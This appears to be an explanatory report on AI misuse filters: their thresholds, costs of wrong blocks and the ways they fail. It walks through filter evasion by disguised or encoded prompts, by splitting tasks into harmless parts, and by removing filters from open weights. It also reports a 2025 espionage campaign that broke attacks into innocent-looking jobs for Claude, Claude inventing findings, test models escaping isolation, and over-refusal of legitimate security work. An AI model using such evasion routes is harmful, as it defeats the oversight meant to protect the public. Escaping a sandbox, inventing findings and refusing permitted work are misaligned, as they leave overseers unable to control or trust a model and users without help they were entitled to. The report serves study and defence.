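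Even a filter that can be broken is useful, because it can compensate for a fault in the model. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in the weeks before its release in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with its separate biology classifiers switched off rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, although earlier models had refused them. Variants with the full safeguards refused every such request. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused them all even without the classifiers. SecureBio could find the fault only by testing the model without the classifiers, because they had hidden it in the complete product.

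### Rating the conversation after the reply

The filters described so far all have to decide within moments whether to stop an exchange. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, Anthropic, October 2026) describes a method without that time limit, in which Claude rates each conversation just after replying. The system adds a short hidden instruction, and Claude states whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. Claude also gives a one-sentence reason.

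Anthropic uses self-assessment to find people misusing the service, so that it can act against their accounts and improve the classifiers that block. Self-assessment doesn't block anything itself, because the user already has the answer by the time Claude produces the rating.

This check needs little extra computation because it reuses intermediate results that the model still holds in memory after processing the conversation. A separate classifier would have to process the conversation from the beginning. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, the check adds less than 2% to the computation.

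On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so a harmful conversation that both missed would not count as a miss. A 1% false positive rate would be very high for a filter that blocked answers, but here a false alarm has no immediate effect on the user.

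Anthropic trained the skill in two stages, according to 凤凰网. Claude first learned to imitate assessments written by a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had the full safety rules. Anthropic then rewarded Claude for correct format, correct classification and priority scores close to Mythos Preview's. When the researchers removed all examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, Claude still detected nearly as many cases of the missing kind. This suggests that it had learned something more general than a list of forbidden topics. In a test of four models at a 1% false positive rate, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%.

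When Anthropic tested the same method as a way to block attacks in real time, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%. An attacker whose request is blocked also knows to change something and try again. Anthropic instead flags requests without alerting the attacker, groups the flags by customer every night, and sends accounts with several serious ones to its safety team. This exposed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single customer, which Anthropic reported to the American centre for missing and exploited children. It also led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code to automate investment scams.

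O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a jailbreak that persuades the model to cooperate may also affect its judgement of the conversation. A separate classifier may be less capable, but it does not share the model's state. O'Shei expects companies to keep both, and Anthropic describes self-assessment as one layer among several. The objection is strongest when the model itself intends to deceive, since it could also lie in its assessment.

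### Rules supplied at run time

A Constitutional Classifier learns its rules during training, so changing them requires retraining. Some open-weight guard models instead take the rules as part of their input. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) accepts a written policy or a list of categories along with the conversation, then labels the user's message and the model's answer as safe or unsafe. The operator can also have it reason before labelling.

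A filter model with public weights that follows a written policy suits an organisation whose rules differ from the developer's. A hospital and a school could give the same model different instructions, so that it allows detailed questions about overdoses at the hospital but blocks them at the school. The hospital can change its policy in an afternoon. But the model has to interpret the policy again for each exchange, and a vague sentence may lead to different decisions in similar cases. Because the weights are public, attackers can also practise on their own copy for as long as they like.

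One remedy for inconsistent interpretation is to separate the facts of an exchange from the rules that apply to them. Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, use a language model to establish the facts and a logic program to apply the rules. They first turn the written policy into a set of simple statements, such as "the request is harmful" and "the model refused", and rules that connect them. This happens once per policy. For each exchange, a language model then judges whether every statement is true. PL-Guard takes the probabilities q(True) and q(False) that the model assigns to the two words as its next token, and calculates

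p = q(True) / (q(True) + q(False)).

The logic program combines these probabilities. Suppose a rule defines an answer as unsafe if the request is harmful and the answer contains harmful instructions, and the model gives these two statements probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. If the program treats them as independent, the probability that the answer is unsafe is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so PL-Guard instructs the model to refuse or rewrite. An auditor can look up which statement and which rule led to the decision. Multiplying the probabilities is a simplification because harmful requests and harmful answers tend to occur together.

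PL-Guard judges an answer by the single most probable rule for unsafe answers, rather than by the combined probability that any rule applies. Chatterji and colleagues chose this because small probabilities accumulate across the many rules of a detailed policy. Ten independent rules at 10% each would give a 65% chance that at least one applied. The check that Bengio and colleagues propose for Scientist AI has the same problem when a rule has many plausible readings. Using only the most probable rule avoids this accumulation, but may let through an answer that is slightly suspect under many rules.

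Chatterji and colleagues tested PL-Guard on XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones. Many of the safe prompts sound dangerous, such as one asking how to kill a Python process (a running program). For comparison, they tested the same model with no guard, with the policy added to its prompt, and with a language model acting as judge.

| Method | Harmful help on unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
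|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Policy in the prompt | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| Language model as judge | 6.0% | 5.2% |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% | 14.4% |

PL-Guard gave harmful help on one unsafe prompt, while the judge let through twelve. But PL-Guard also refused 36 safe prompts against the judge's 13, so part of its advantage may come from being stricter. A comparison at equal refusal rates would show how much the logic contributes. Making policies more detailed, from 4 statements to 16, reduced both kinds of error, but increasing them to 24 made no further difference.

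The test used ordinary prompts, without the disguises that red-teamers use, so the 0.5% is not comparable with Anthropic's results. PL-Guard also took about 30 seconds per prompt, including the time to write and revise the answer, while the unguarded model took 12 seconds.

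## Where should the threshold lie, and what does a wrong block cost?

PL-Guard refuses when it estimates the probability of harm to be above one half. That threshold is right only if refusing a harmless request is exactly as bad as helping with a harmful one. A programmer who is refused an answer about how to kill a Python process loses a few minutes, while a working recipe for a nerve agent could kill many people. A guardrail against weapons therefore needs a much lower threshold, and how much lower depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

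### From costs to a threshold

Suppose an item (a query, an answer or an action) has probability p of being harmful. Let B be the cost of blocking it if it is harmless, and L the cost of releasing it if it is harmful. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected costs are:

- blocking: (1 − p) × B
- releasing: p × L

Blocking is cheaper when p × L > (1 − p) × B, which rearranges to

p > B / (B + L).

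If a miss is as bad as a wrong block, the guardrail should block anything with more than a 50% chance of harm. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. If a wrong block wastes $1 of somebody's time and a miss does $1 billion of damage, the threshold is about one in a billion.

If a guardrail had to block every request with more than a one-in-a-million chance of harm, it would block the whole subject of viruses, because nobody could show that even an ordinary question about them is that safe. Anthropic came close to this in June 2026, when it launched Fable 5 with a filter that stopped almost all biology queries. Anthropic argued that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. It also deliberately blocks some cybersecurity requests that it knows are likely to be harmless. It calls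 these requests a "safety margin", which it made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The one-in-a-million rule supports such a margin, because a request that is 99% likely to be harmless still has a 1% chance of harm, which is far above the threshold.

L should include only the harm that the release adds. If an attacker could get the same help from a textbook or another model, blocking the answer prevents little harm. Soon after Fable 5 launched, Amazon researchers found a way to make it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. L was close to zero by that measure. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time and accepted more false positives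 in routine coding and debugging.

After learning of the Amazon report, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both models for all users for nearly three weeks. A developer's L can therefore be much larger than the harm to the public, while most of B falls on users. This gives a developer a reason to set the threshold lower than would be best for the public. A developer can also have a reason to set it too high, because it loses customers through wrong blocks and would bear only part of the harm from a pandemic.

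### Why most blocks hit harmless conversations

Even an accurate guardrail blocks mostly harmless conversations if harmful ones are rare. Take a service with these invented figures:

- 10 million conversations a day, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful
- a guardrail that blocks 95% of harmful conversations and 0.05% of harmless ones

Of 10 million conversations, 100 are harmful, and the guardrail blocks 95 of them. It also blocks about 5,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, so just under 2% of its blocks (95 of about 5,095) are correct.

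The guardrail may still be worth using. It makes about 53 wrong blocks for every right one, so it does more good than harm if a miss is more than 53 times as harmful as a wrong block. But a block is very weak evidence against the person who triggered it. In *SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026), a design for guardrails on high-risk AI, a risky text is enough to restrict the answer, but any action against the user requires corroboration and review by a person.

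Before applying the cost rule, an operator also has to correct the classifier's score for how rare harm is in real traffic. Suppose half of the training examples were harmful, and the classifier gives a conversation a 90% probability of harm, or odds of 9 to 1. In traffic where only 1 conversation in 100,000 is harmful, the same evidence gives odds of about 9 to 100,000.

A second check can remove many of the wrong blocks. For example, it might look only at conversations that the first check flagged, and confirm 95% of the harmful ones and 2% of the harmless ones. The operator can add the second check and leave the first unchanged, or can also lower the first check's threshold so that it flags 99% of harmful conversations and 1% of harmless ones.

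| Arrangement (invented figures) | Harmful blocked, out of 100 | Harmless blocked | Share of blocks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 95 | 5,000 | 1.9% |
| Second check added | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Second check added, first check's threshold lowered | 94 | 2,000 | 4.5% |

Adding the second check cuts wrong blocks by 98% but doubles the misses, from 5 to 10. Lowering the first threshold as well recovers most of those misses and still leaves 60% fewer wrong blocks than the first check alone. Real results would probably be worse than the second row, because harmless conversations that one classifier wrongly flags are often wrongly flagged by another.

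Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a two-stage search for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts looked for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed those, and the search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. The first scan could flag 2% of the transcripts without inconveniencing users because nobody was waiting for an answer.

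Two checks can also work the other way round, with either one able to block. This reduces misses, but the wrong blocks of both checks add up. If each check misses 5% of harmful items and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 0.25%. Eslamimehr shows how much depends on that independence. Let γ be the probability of a failure that affects every check at once, such as a disguise absent from their shared training data. If the checks are otherwise independent and have miss rates ε₁, ε₂ and so on, then

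P(all miss) ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ × ε₂ × …

With γ = 1%, the limit for the two checks is about 1.25%, five times the figure for independent checks. More checks of the same kind can't bring the limit below 1%, though each could still add wrong blocks.

### How small risks add up

The cost rule deals with one decision, but a service makes millions. If a guardrail releases n items and each has an independent probability r of causing harm, then

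P(at least one harm) = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e⁻ⁿʳ.

If each conversation carries a one-in-a-million risk of harm, the chance of at least one harm in a million conversations is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63%. A service with 10 million conversations a day would reach a million in under two and a half hours. To keep the chance of any harm in a year below 1%, it would need an average risk of about 3 in a trillion per conversation. Confirming this by testing would take about a trillion tests without a failure.

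The total risk depends on the average risk of what the guardrail releases, and most conversations are far below the threshold. It also depends on whether the risks are independent. Suppose a million people receive the same answer, and the only doubt is whether the method in it works at all. The method then works either for all of them or for none, so the chance of harm could stay much closer to one in a million.

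The cost rule weighs the expected loss from each item against the benefit of releasing it, so it still holds when harms that a society can absorb add up. It is less convincing for an irreversible catastrophe, because enough small conveniences could, in principle, justify any risk. Eslamimehr therefore puts a ceiling on catastrophic risk. The system first rules out every response above the ceiling, and considers usefulness, privacy and delay only when choosing among the rest.

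SAGE also allows for the possibility that the risk estimate is wrong. If ε is the weight given to that doubt, the system uses

K = (1 − ε) × (estimated loss) + ε × (worst possible loss),

with losses on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer with an estimated loss of 0.001 and a worst case of 1 gets K ≈ 0.011 when ε is 1%. One per cent of doubt has raised the risk elevenfold, and a guardrail with a low ceiling would now reject an answer that it would otherwise have allowed. The ceiling still applies to each exchange separately, though, so it doesn't limit the total risk over a year.

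### What tests of the trade-off found

Kumar and colleagues propose that a guardrail can't reduce missed harm without making answers less useful, blocking more harmless content or taking longer. They define lost usefulness as E[U(y) − U(y′)], the average drop in an answer's usefulness score U when the guardrail changes answer y into y′. In 2025 they tested commercial filters, open-source filters and general language models acting as judges. They scored each guardrail from 0 to 1 on each of several sets of attacks and harmless prompts. Some of the harmless prompts were chosen because they sound dangerous.

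Microsoft's Azure filter scored a perfect 1.000 on one set of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts, and 0.010 on one set of attacks. It made no mistakes on the harmless prompts because it blocked almost nothing. When researchers told Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to reason step by step before judging, its score rose from 0.78 to 0.90 on a set of jailbreaks but fell from 0.96 to 0.82 on the harmless prompts. Its average time on the attack sets rose from 0.4 to 1.9 seconds.

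These models are now old, and even at the time the results didn't support the claim that every gain in safety requires a trade-off. In the study, a commercial filter from Enkrypt AI, where the researchers work, beat another commercial filter on all ten sets of prompts and was also faster. A better classifier can miss fewer dangerous prompts and also wrongly block fewer harmless ones.

Anthropic says it has achieved this with Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026), early testing recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Raising the threshold would also reduce blocks, so these figures support Anthropic's claim only if the safeguards are as robust as before, as Anthropic says they are.

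There may be more to gain from reducing wrong blocks than from further reducing harmful help. Eslamimehr sent 84 test cases to each of ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Estimates of harmful help were low, and the models differed mainly in how well they handled harmless requests and redirected people whose requests they refused. But other AI models judged the answers, and each test case was tried only once, so the study provides little evidence about how the models would handle a persistent attacker.

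### Knowledge that serves attackers and defenders

Better classifiers can't remove every wrong block, because some knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can help or harm. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic tested how well Mythos 5 could predict whether the outer shell of a small virus would still assemble after a genetic change. Gene therapy uses such viruses to carry treatments into cells, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. In cases like these, an honest researcher and an attacker may need the same answer. An attacker can also make a dangerous task look like ordinary research.

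In cybersecurity, a wrong block can leave people less safe. ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) is a senior product engineer's account of asking Claude Code for easy ways to make their own product more secure. Claude found a flaw that needed a one-line fix before the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer turned to GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, which confirmed the flaw and helped fix it. If no other model had been available, the flaw might have stayed open, and B would have included the cost of any later attack.

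This looks at least partly like a false positive under Anthropic's own rules. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says that anyone may use its general models to find flaws in their own source code and patch known ones. But the engineer also wanted to know whether published attack code would work against the product, and Anthropic warns that its classifiers may interrupt this kind of testing.

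The engineer objects that criminals don't ask for permission and can use open-weight models with the refusals removed. This argument is strong for routine flaws, and Anthropic's tests after the Amazon report support it. It is weaker for flaws that only the best models can find. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. A security firm also told Anthropic that every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Attackers couldn't easily replace that help, which raises L, but defenders couldn't either, which raises B. A more capable model therefore doesn't automatically call for a lower threshold.

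The same blog post compares AI to a kitchen knife, which anyone can buy without showing identification. The comparison leaves out the size of the worst case. One person with a good exploit can attack thousands of companies at once, while a knife attacker can hurt a few people.

Wrong blocks also make it harder for outsiders to judge a model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or passed them to a weaker model. Some evaluators also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic would keep them for 30 days.

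### Verified access

Information about the user may help separate defenders from attackers when the text of a request can't. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 in 1,000 people who ask for a certain exploit are attackers, and that the threshold for blocking is 1 in 10,000. The guardrail should then block the request. If checks on identity and employment reduce the share of attackers to 1 in 100,000, the guardrail should allow the request under the same threshold, because the probability of harm is lower.

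Anthropic now offers Mythos on this principle. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access. For cybersecurity, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
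| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, developing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but longer at present |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None; the US government takes part in the review |

Some uses remain forbidden in every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Approved users may still run into wrong blocks, and approval for cybersecurity doesn't lift the biology filter.

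OpenAI has a comparable programme, Daybreak Access (formerly Trusted Access for Cyber), with tiers called Blue and Red. Its classifiers refuse approved defenders less often but still restrict requests that could enable real-world harm. OpenAI checks applicants' identities, and its account requirements for individuals include hardware security keys, small devices that protect an account even if someone steals the password.

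A verified account holder may still have bad intentions or lose control of the account. Anthropic therefore requires organisations in its programme to replace their access keys at least every seven days, and keeps data to look for misuse. These precautions are sensible, but they add to the burden on honest users. The engineer behind ./techtipsy objected to handing over a passport, waiting days for a decision and giving up any exemption from data storage. The last complaint is only partly right, because organisations that already have such an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it for internal work.

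Helton's *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares the programme to the checks that banks run on their customers. Banks learn what normal activity looks like so they can spot unusual activity, and they examine high-risk customers more closely. In security, the customers who look unusual include professionals whose job is to attack systems with permission. Helton finds it unclear whether Anthropic's motive is safety or protection from legal liability.

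Some honest defenders won't qualify. Anthropic considers whether someone could force an organisation to hand over its access, so a competent security team could be turned down because of the country it works in. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Independent researchers can't apply for the two higher tiers.

### Weaker answers and other graded responses

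Fable's switch to a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity requests) falls between a full answer and a refusal. Anthropic argues that it is far better for the user than a refusal. Switching models instead of refusing also changes where the threshold should lie.

Suppose, again with invented costs, that a full answer to an attacker costs 1,000,000, while an answer from the weaker model gives the attacker less help and costs 100,000. For a harmless user, a refusal costs 10 and a weaker answer costs 2. The cheapest response then depends on the probability of harm:

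- below about 2 in a million, a full answer
- from 2 to 80 in a million, the weaker model
- above 80 in a million, a refusal

If the guardrail could only answer or refuse, the threshold would be 10 in a million. The weaker model therefore handles some requests that would otherwise have been refused and some that would otherwise have been answered in full. A developer with a fallback can justify intervening more often, as Anthropic did at Fable 5's launch, although the safeguards still triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The argument fails if the weaker model is nearly as useful to an attacker as the stronger one, or if it also refuses. The engineer behind ./techtipsy complained that the older model did refuse.

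Monitoring is another intermediate response. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that Anthropic sorts cybersecurity prompts into those it allows, monitors or blocks. Monitoring reduces honest users' privacy somewhat but doesn't interrupt their work. It suits requests that become dangerous only as part of a pattern, but is a poor choice when a single answer could cause harm.

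Eslamimehr proposes five levels of response: a normal answer, a limited safe answer, a refusal that points to a safer alternative, an internal review, and an incident response that someone with authority has already approved. When uncertainty is high, the system sends the case to internal review if it has permission, and otherwise refuses and points the user to a safer alternative. The classifier can't trigger the fifth level on its own, so a false positive alone can't lead the company to report someone to the police.

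### What a refusal gives away

A refusal to review code can itself reveal that the code has a flaw. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* calls the use of this signal "Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery". Suppose someone asks a model to review many code files, one at a time, and 2% of them contain a serious flaw. If the guardrail blocks 60% of the reviews that uncover a flaw and 5% of the others (invented figures), a block raises the chance that a file is flawed from 2% to about 20%. The user can then look more closely at the blocked files, perhaps with another model. CrowdStrike, a security company, presents this as a technique for defenders, but an attacker with a copy of the code could use it too.

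Concealing the block would weaken the signal, but it would also keep honest users from knowing that they had received a worse answer. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with hidden limits on help with developing advanced language models, and expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, it made them visible. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that "we made the wrong tradeoff", and warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

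A guardrail that checked only the query would reveal less, because its decision couldn't depend on what the model had found in the code. But it couldn't use the evidence in the answer, which helps a filter detect disguised attacks and avoid some wrong blocks.

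## How do users get past filters, and what can no filter prevent?

Evidence in the answer is useful only if a filter is running and the harm shows in the text it reads. Filters fail for four main reasons:

- A user disguises a dangerous request or answer, and the filter misreads it.
- A user splits a harmful task into parts that each look harmless.
- The model runs without a filter because its weights are public or stolen.
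- The operator has switched the filter off, for a test or for an approved customer.

A more accurate classifier will catch more disguises. It does much less about split tasks, and nothing when no filter is running.

### Disguised requests

A disguise works when the model can understand a text but the filter can't. Filters are usually smaller than the models they guard, so a user may find a language or code that only the model handles well. A developer who upgrades the model but not the filter can therefore make the system easier to attack. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2025, gives this as one reason why more capable models don't necessarily have better safeguards. The institute compared models' scores on the GPQA science questions with how well they resisted attacks in a public competition. The GPQA scores accounted for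 less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

Users can also disguise who they are, for example by claiming to have permission to test a company's network. Even a filter that interprets the request correctly may have no way to check the claim.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, there are models for which no fast filter can catch every disguised harmful prompt.

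In their setting, the filter reads each prompt and either rejects it or passes it to an untrusted model. The filter must accept nearly all harmless prompts, or it could succeed by rejecting everything. Its designers can experiment with the model beforehand, but in use the filter lacks full access to the model's weights and runs much faster than the model.

The proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, which locks up a message so that the sender can lock it quickly but anyone else needs a set amount of computing time to open it. A version from 1996 multiplies two large prime numbers, p and q, to get n, and uses as its key the remainder after dividing a huge power of some number r by n:

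r^(2ᵗ) mod n

Without p and q, the only known way to find the key is to square r, keep the remainder, and repeat t times. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra computers don't help. Someone who has p and q can first replace the exponent 2ᵗ with its far smaller remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

For example, if p = 5, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the slow route takes ten squarings and ends at 16. The shortcut first divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 4 × 10 = 40, which leaves a remainder of 24. It then divides 2²⁴ by 55, which also leaves 16. If t is a billion, the slow route takes a billion squarings in a row, while the shortcut takes a few thousand.

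An attacker can quickly encode a harmful request so that decoding it takes much longer. Ball and colleagues show that the encoded request can be hidden in a prompt that looks just like an innocent user's, and they construct a model that finds the request, decodes it and carries it out. A filter without enough time to decode the request does essentially no better than guessing whether the prompt is harmful.

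The theorem shows that such models can exist, but not that any model on the market is one. Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way. Ordinary models don't search their prompts for hidden puzzles. The theorem also covers only checks on the prompt. The model in the proof gives its harmful answer openly, so a check on the answer could still block it. Nor does the theorem cover a linear probe like Anthropic's, because the probe reads the activations of a model that has already solved the puzzle.

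Ball and colleagues defend the result by pointing out that cryptographic weaknesses that once looked artificial later led to real attacks. They cite a flaw in programs on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, that attackers used in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. One example isn't enough to tell how often this happens, but it is a reason not to dismiss the theorem as a curiosity.

They also prove stronger versions for a model that cooperates with the attacker. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, they can hide requests from any filter that runs in a practical amount of time, even one more powerful than the model. Ordinary users don't share a key with the model, but someone who had tampered with its training might.

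Ball and colleagues present these results as a challenge to Scientist AI, among other proposals. Bengio and colleagues want the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, which would avoid the limit on fast filters. Ball and colleagues reply that it is then unclear why anyone would use the untrusted AI, since the trusted one could do the same work with similar computing resources. One answer is that the two have different jobs, because Scientist AI estimates probabilities, while a company may want an agent that carries out tasks. The theorem is a bigger problem for a cascade, which relies on a first classifier that uses little computation.

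### Limits on checking the answer

A filter that checks answers has more evidence than one that checks queries, and Ball and colleagues let it use more computing power than the model. They still prove that for every model there is another, about as fast, that gives harmful answers no practical filter can tell apart from the first model's. Harm in this theorem means what an answer would actually do in the world, which neither the model nor the filter can look up in advance.

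The proof defines harm so that it depends on a puzzle that no filter has time to solve. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, so their theorem matters little for the recipe for a known poison. It matters more for answers whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as a complicated plan for cutting a firm's costs that subtly excludes certain kinds of client.

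Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, reach a similar conclusion by considering codes. They treat a filter as a function f and the permitted texts as a set P:

- f(x) = x if x is in P
- f(x) = a permitted replacement, such as a refusal, if it isn't

They add the requirement that if the filter forbids a text, it must also forbid any coded version that the user can decode.

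Suppose a model can give only four answers, of which A and B are permitted and C and D are forbidden. A user sets up a code with the model in which A stands for C and B stands for D. A filter can't distinguish an A that means A from one that means C, so it has to block A, and it has to block B for the same reason. Without information about a user's codes, the filter must either forbid everything or permit everything.

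This argument assumes that the model applies any code without mistakes and that the filter can't discover the code. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that models often make mistakes, although a tool that runs programs can make them more reliable. Disguises also lowered the model's accuracy in the tests by Cunningham and colleagues. A filter that reads the query alongside the answer may find the user's explanation of the code. The theorem rules out a filter that is never wrong about answers read on their own, but not one that stops nearly all the attacks people actually try.

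Filters that read the query are also limited, because a user's instructions can amount to a computer program. By Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, no procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property (unless all programs have it or none do). Glukhov and colleagues concede that this doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. A cautious filter can also reject every program that it can't verify, though this produces many false positives. Antivirus software is useful despite facing the same difficulty.

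### Tasks split into harmless parts

A filter can classify every answer correctly and still fail to prevent harm if the user splits a task into separate requests. Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. The user asks for a forbidden text in parts. Each part is permitted on its own, so the filter lets it through, and the user combines the parts elsewhere, following a structure that shows how they fit together.

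Splitting a task works only if every essential part has an innocent use and the user knows the task's structure or can learn it. It therefore helps a specialist more than a beginner. If one essential part is useful only for harm, a filter can stop the whole task by blocking that part. The argument leaves open whether checking many requests together would succeed.

Glukhov and colleagues consider limiting a model to a list of approved texts, but this would make it far less useful. They recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, where engineers routinely manage risks they can't eliminate. The usual methods include controlling who has access and monitoring what users do.

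Monitoring whole accounts can catch attackers whose individual requests are only weak evidence of misuse, unless they spread those requests over several accounts. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 user in 100,000 is an attacker, and that an attacker is twice as likely as an honest user to make each of ten requests. One such request raises the probability that its sender is an attacker to about 2 in 100,000. If a single account makes all ten, and each is independent evidence, the odds rise by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, to about 1 in 100. A check that blocks accounts at 1 in 10,000 would intervene at the fourth request. If the attacker makes each request from a different account, every account stays at about 2 in 100,000 and the check never intervenes.

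A company can try to link accounts that belong to the same attacker, but it can't link them to requests the attacker sent to a competitor's model unless the companies share information.

The best-known case of splitting is a spying campaign that used Claude Code in 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the break-ins succeeded.

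The group wrote software that split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The software kept track of the overall attack, so Claude did not have that context. The operators also falsely claimed to work for genuine security firms that were testing defences.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In Anthropic's example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. The operators made a few decisions themselves, such as when to move from looking for weaknesses to using them, and which data to steal.

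A filter that judged each job separately would have had little evidence of misuse. At its peak, the campaign ran several operations per second, faster than anyone could by hand, and its sustained activity eventually triggered detection in mid-September. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. Monitoring ended the group's use of those accounts, but too late to prevent the successful break-ins. Anthropic later improved its cybersecurity classifiers and began developing ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

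Claude's mistakes also slowed the attackers. It often overstated its findings and occasionally invented them, such as by reporting login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. A more reliable model would have slowed them less. This account comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude and could observe only what the group did with it.

### Models with no filter

Users of an open-weight model can remove its filters and its learned refusals. The developer can't fix a weakness after release, because the copies are on other people's computers. The UK AI Security Institute has seen much less progress in defending these models than in defending closed ones. Anyone who stole a closed model's weights could also remove its filters and refusals.

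In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stays this small, a perfect filter on a new closed model would keep its cyber capabilities from attackers for only about half a year, until open models caught up.

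Specialised AI tools for biology often have no safeguards. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the review that Bengio chairs, cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools, of which only 3% had any safeguards. Among the best-performing tools, 23% had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. A filter on a chatbot therefore covers only part of what AI offers a biologist, though these figures don't measure how much the tools would help someone without training in biology.

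Developers can remove dangerous material from a model's training data so that the model doesn't learn it, and this safeguard can stay with the model after release. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that this method removed the dangerous ability from open-weight models of proteins while leaving other abilities largely intact. The safeguard might not survive fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data, because an attacker who obtained the missing material might be able to teach it to the model.

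### Filters that the operator has switched off

Developers sometimes have good reasons to let a model run without its filters, as in SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra. During such a test, isolating the computer from other systems has to prevent the harm that the filters would otherwise block. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an internal cybersecurity test in which this isolation failed, and models with reduced safeguards broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

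Approved customers create a similar gap, since an attacker could take over their accounts. The UK AI Security Institute also warns about services that let customers fine-tune a model or use it without some of its safeguards, because such services can introduce weaknesses that are hard to fix.

### How much effort does a jailbreak take?

The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. These jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information, and the answers were about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. The institute's figures and *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by one of its researchers (Davies, 2025), show that the effort required varied enormously.

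| Comparison | Less effort | More effort |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| The same model, different subjects | About 10 minutes for other harmful requests | About 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Recent models from different developers, biological misuse | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

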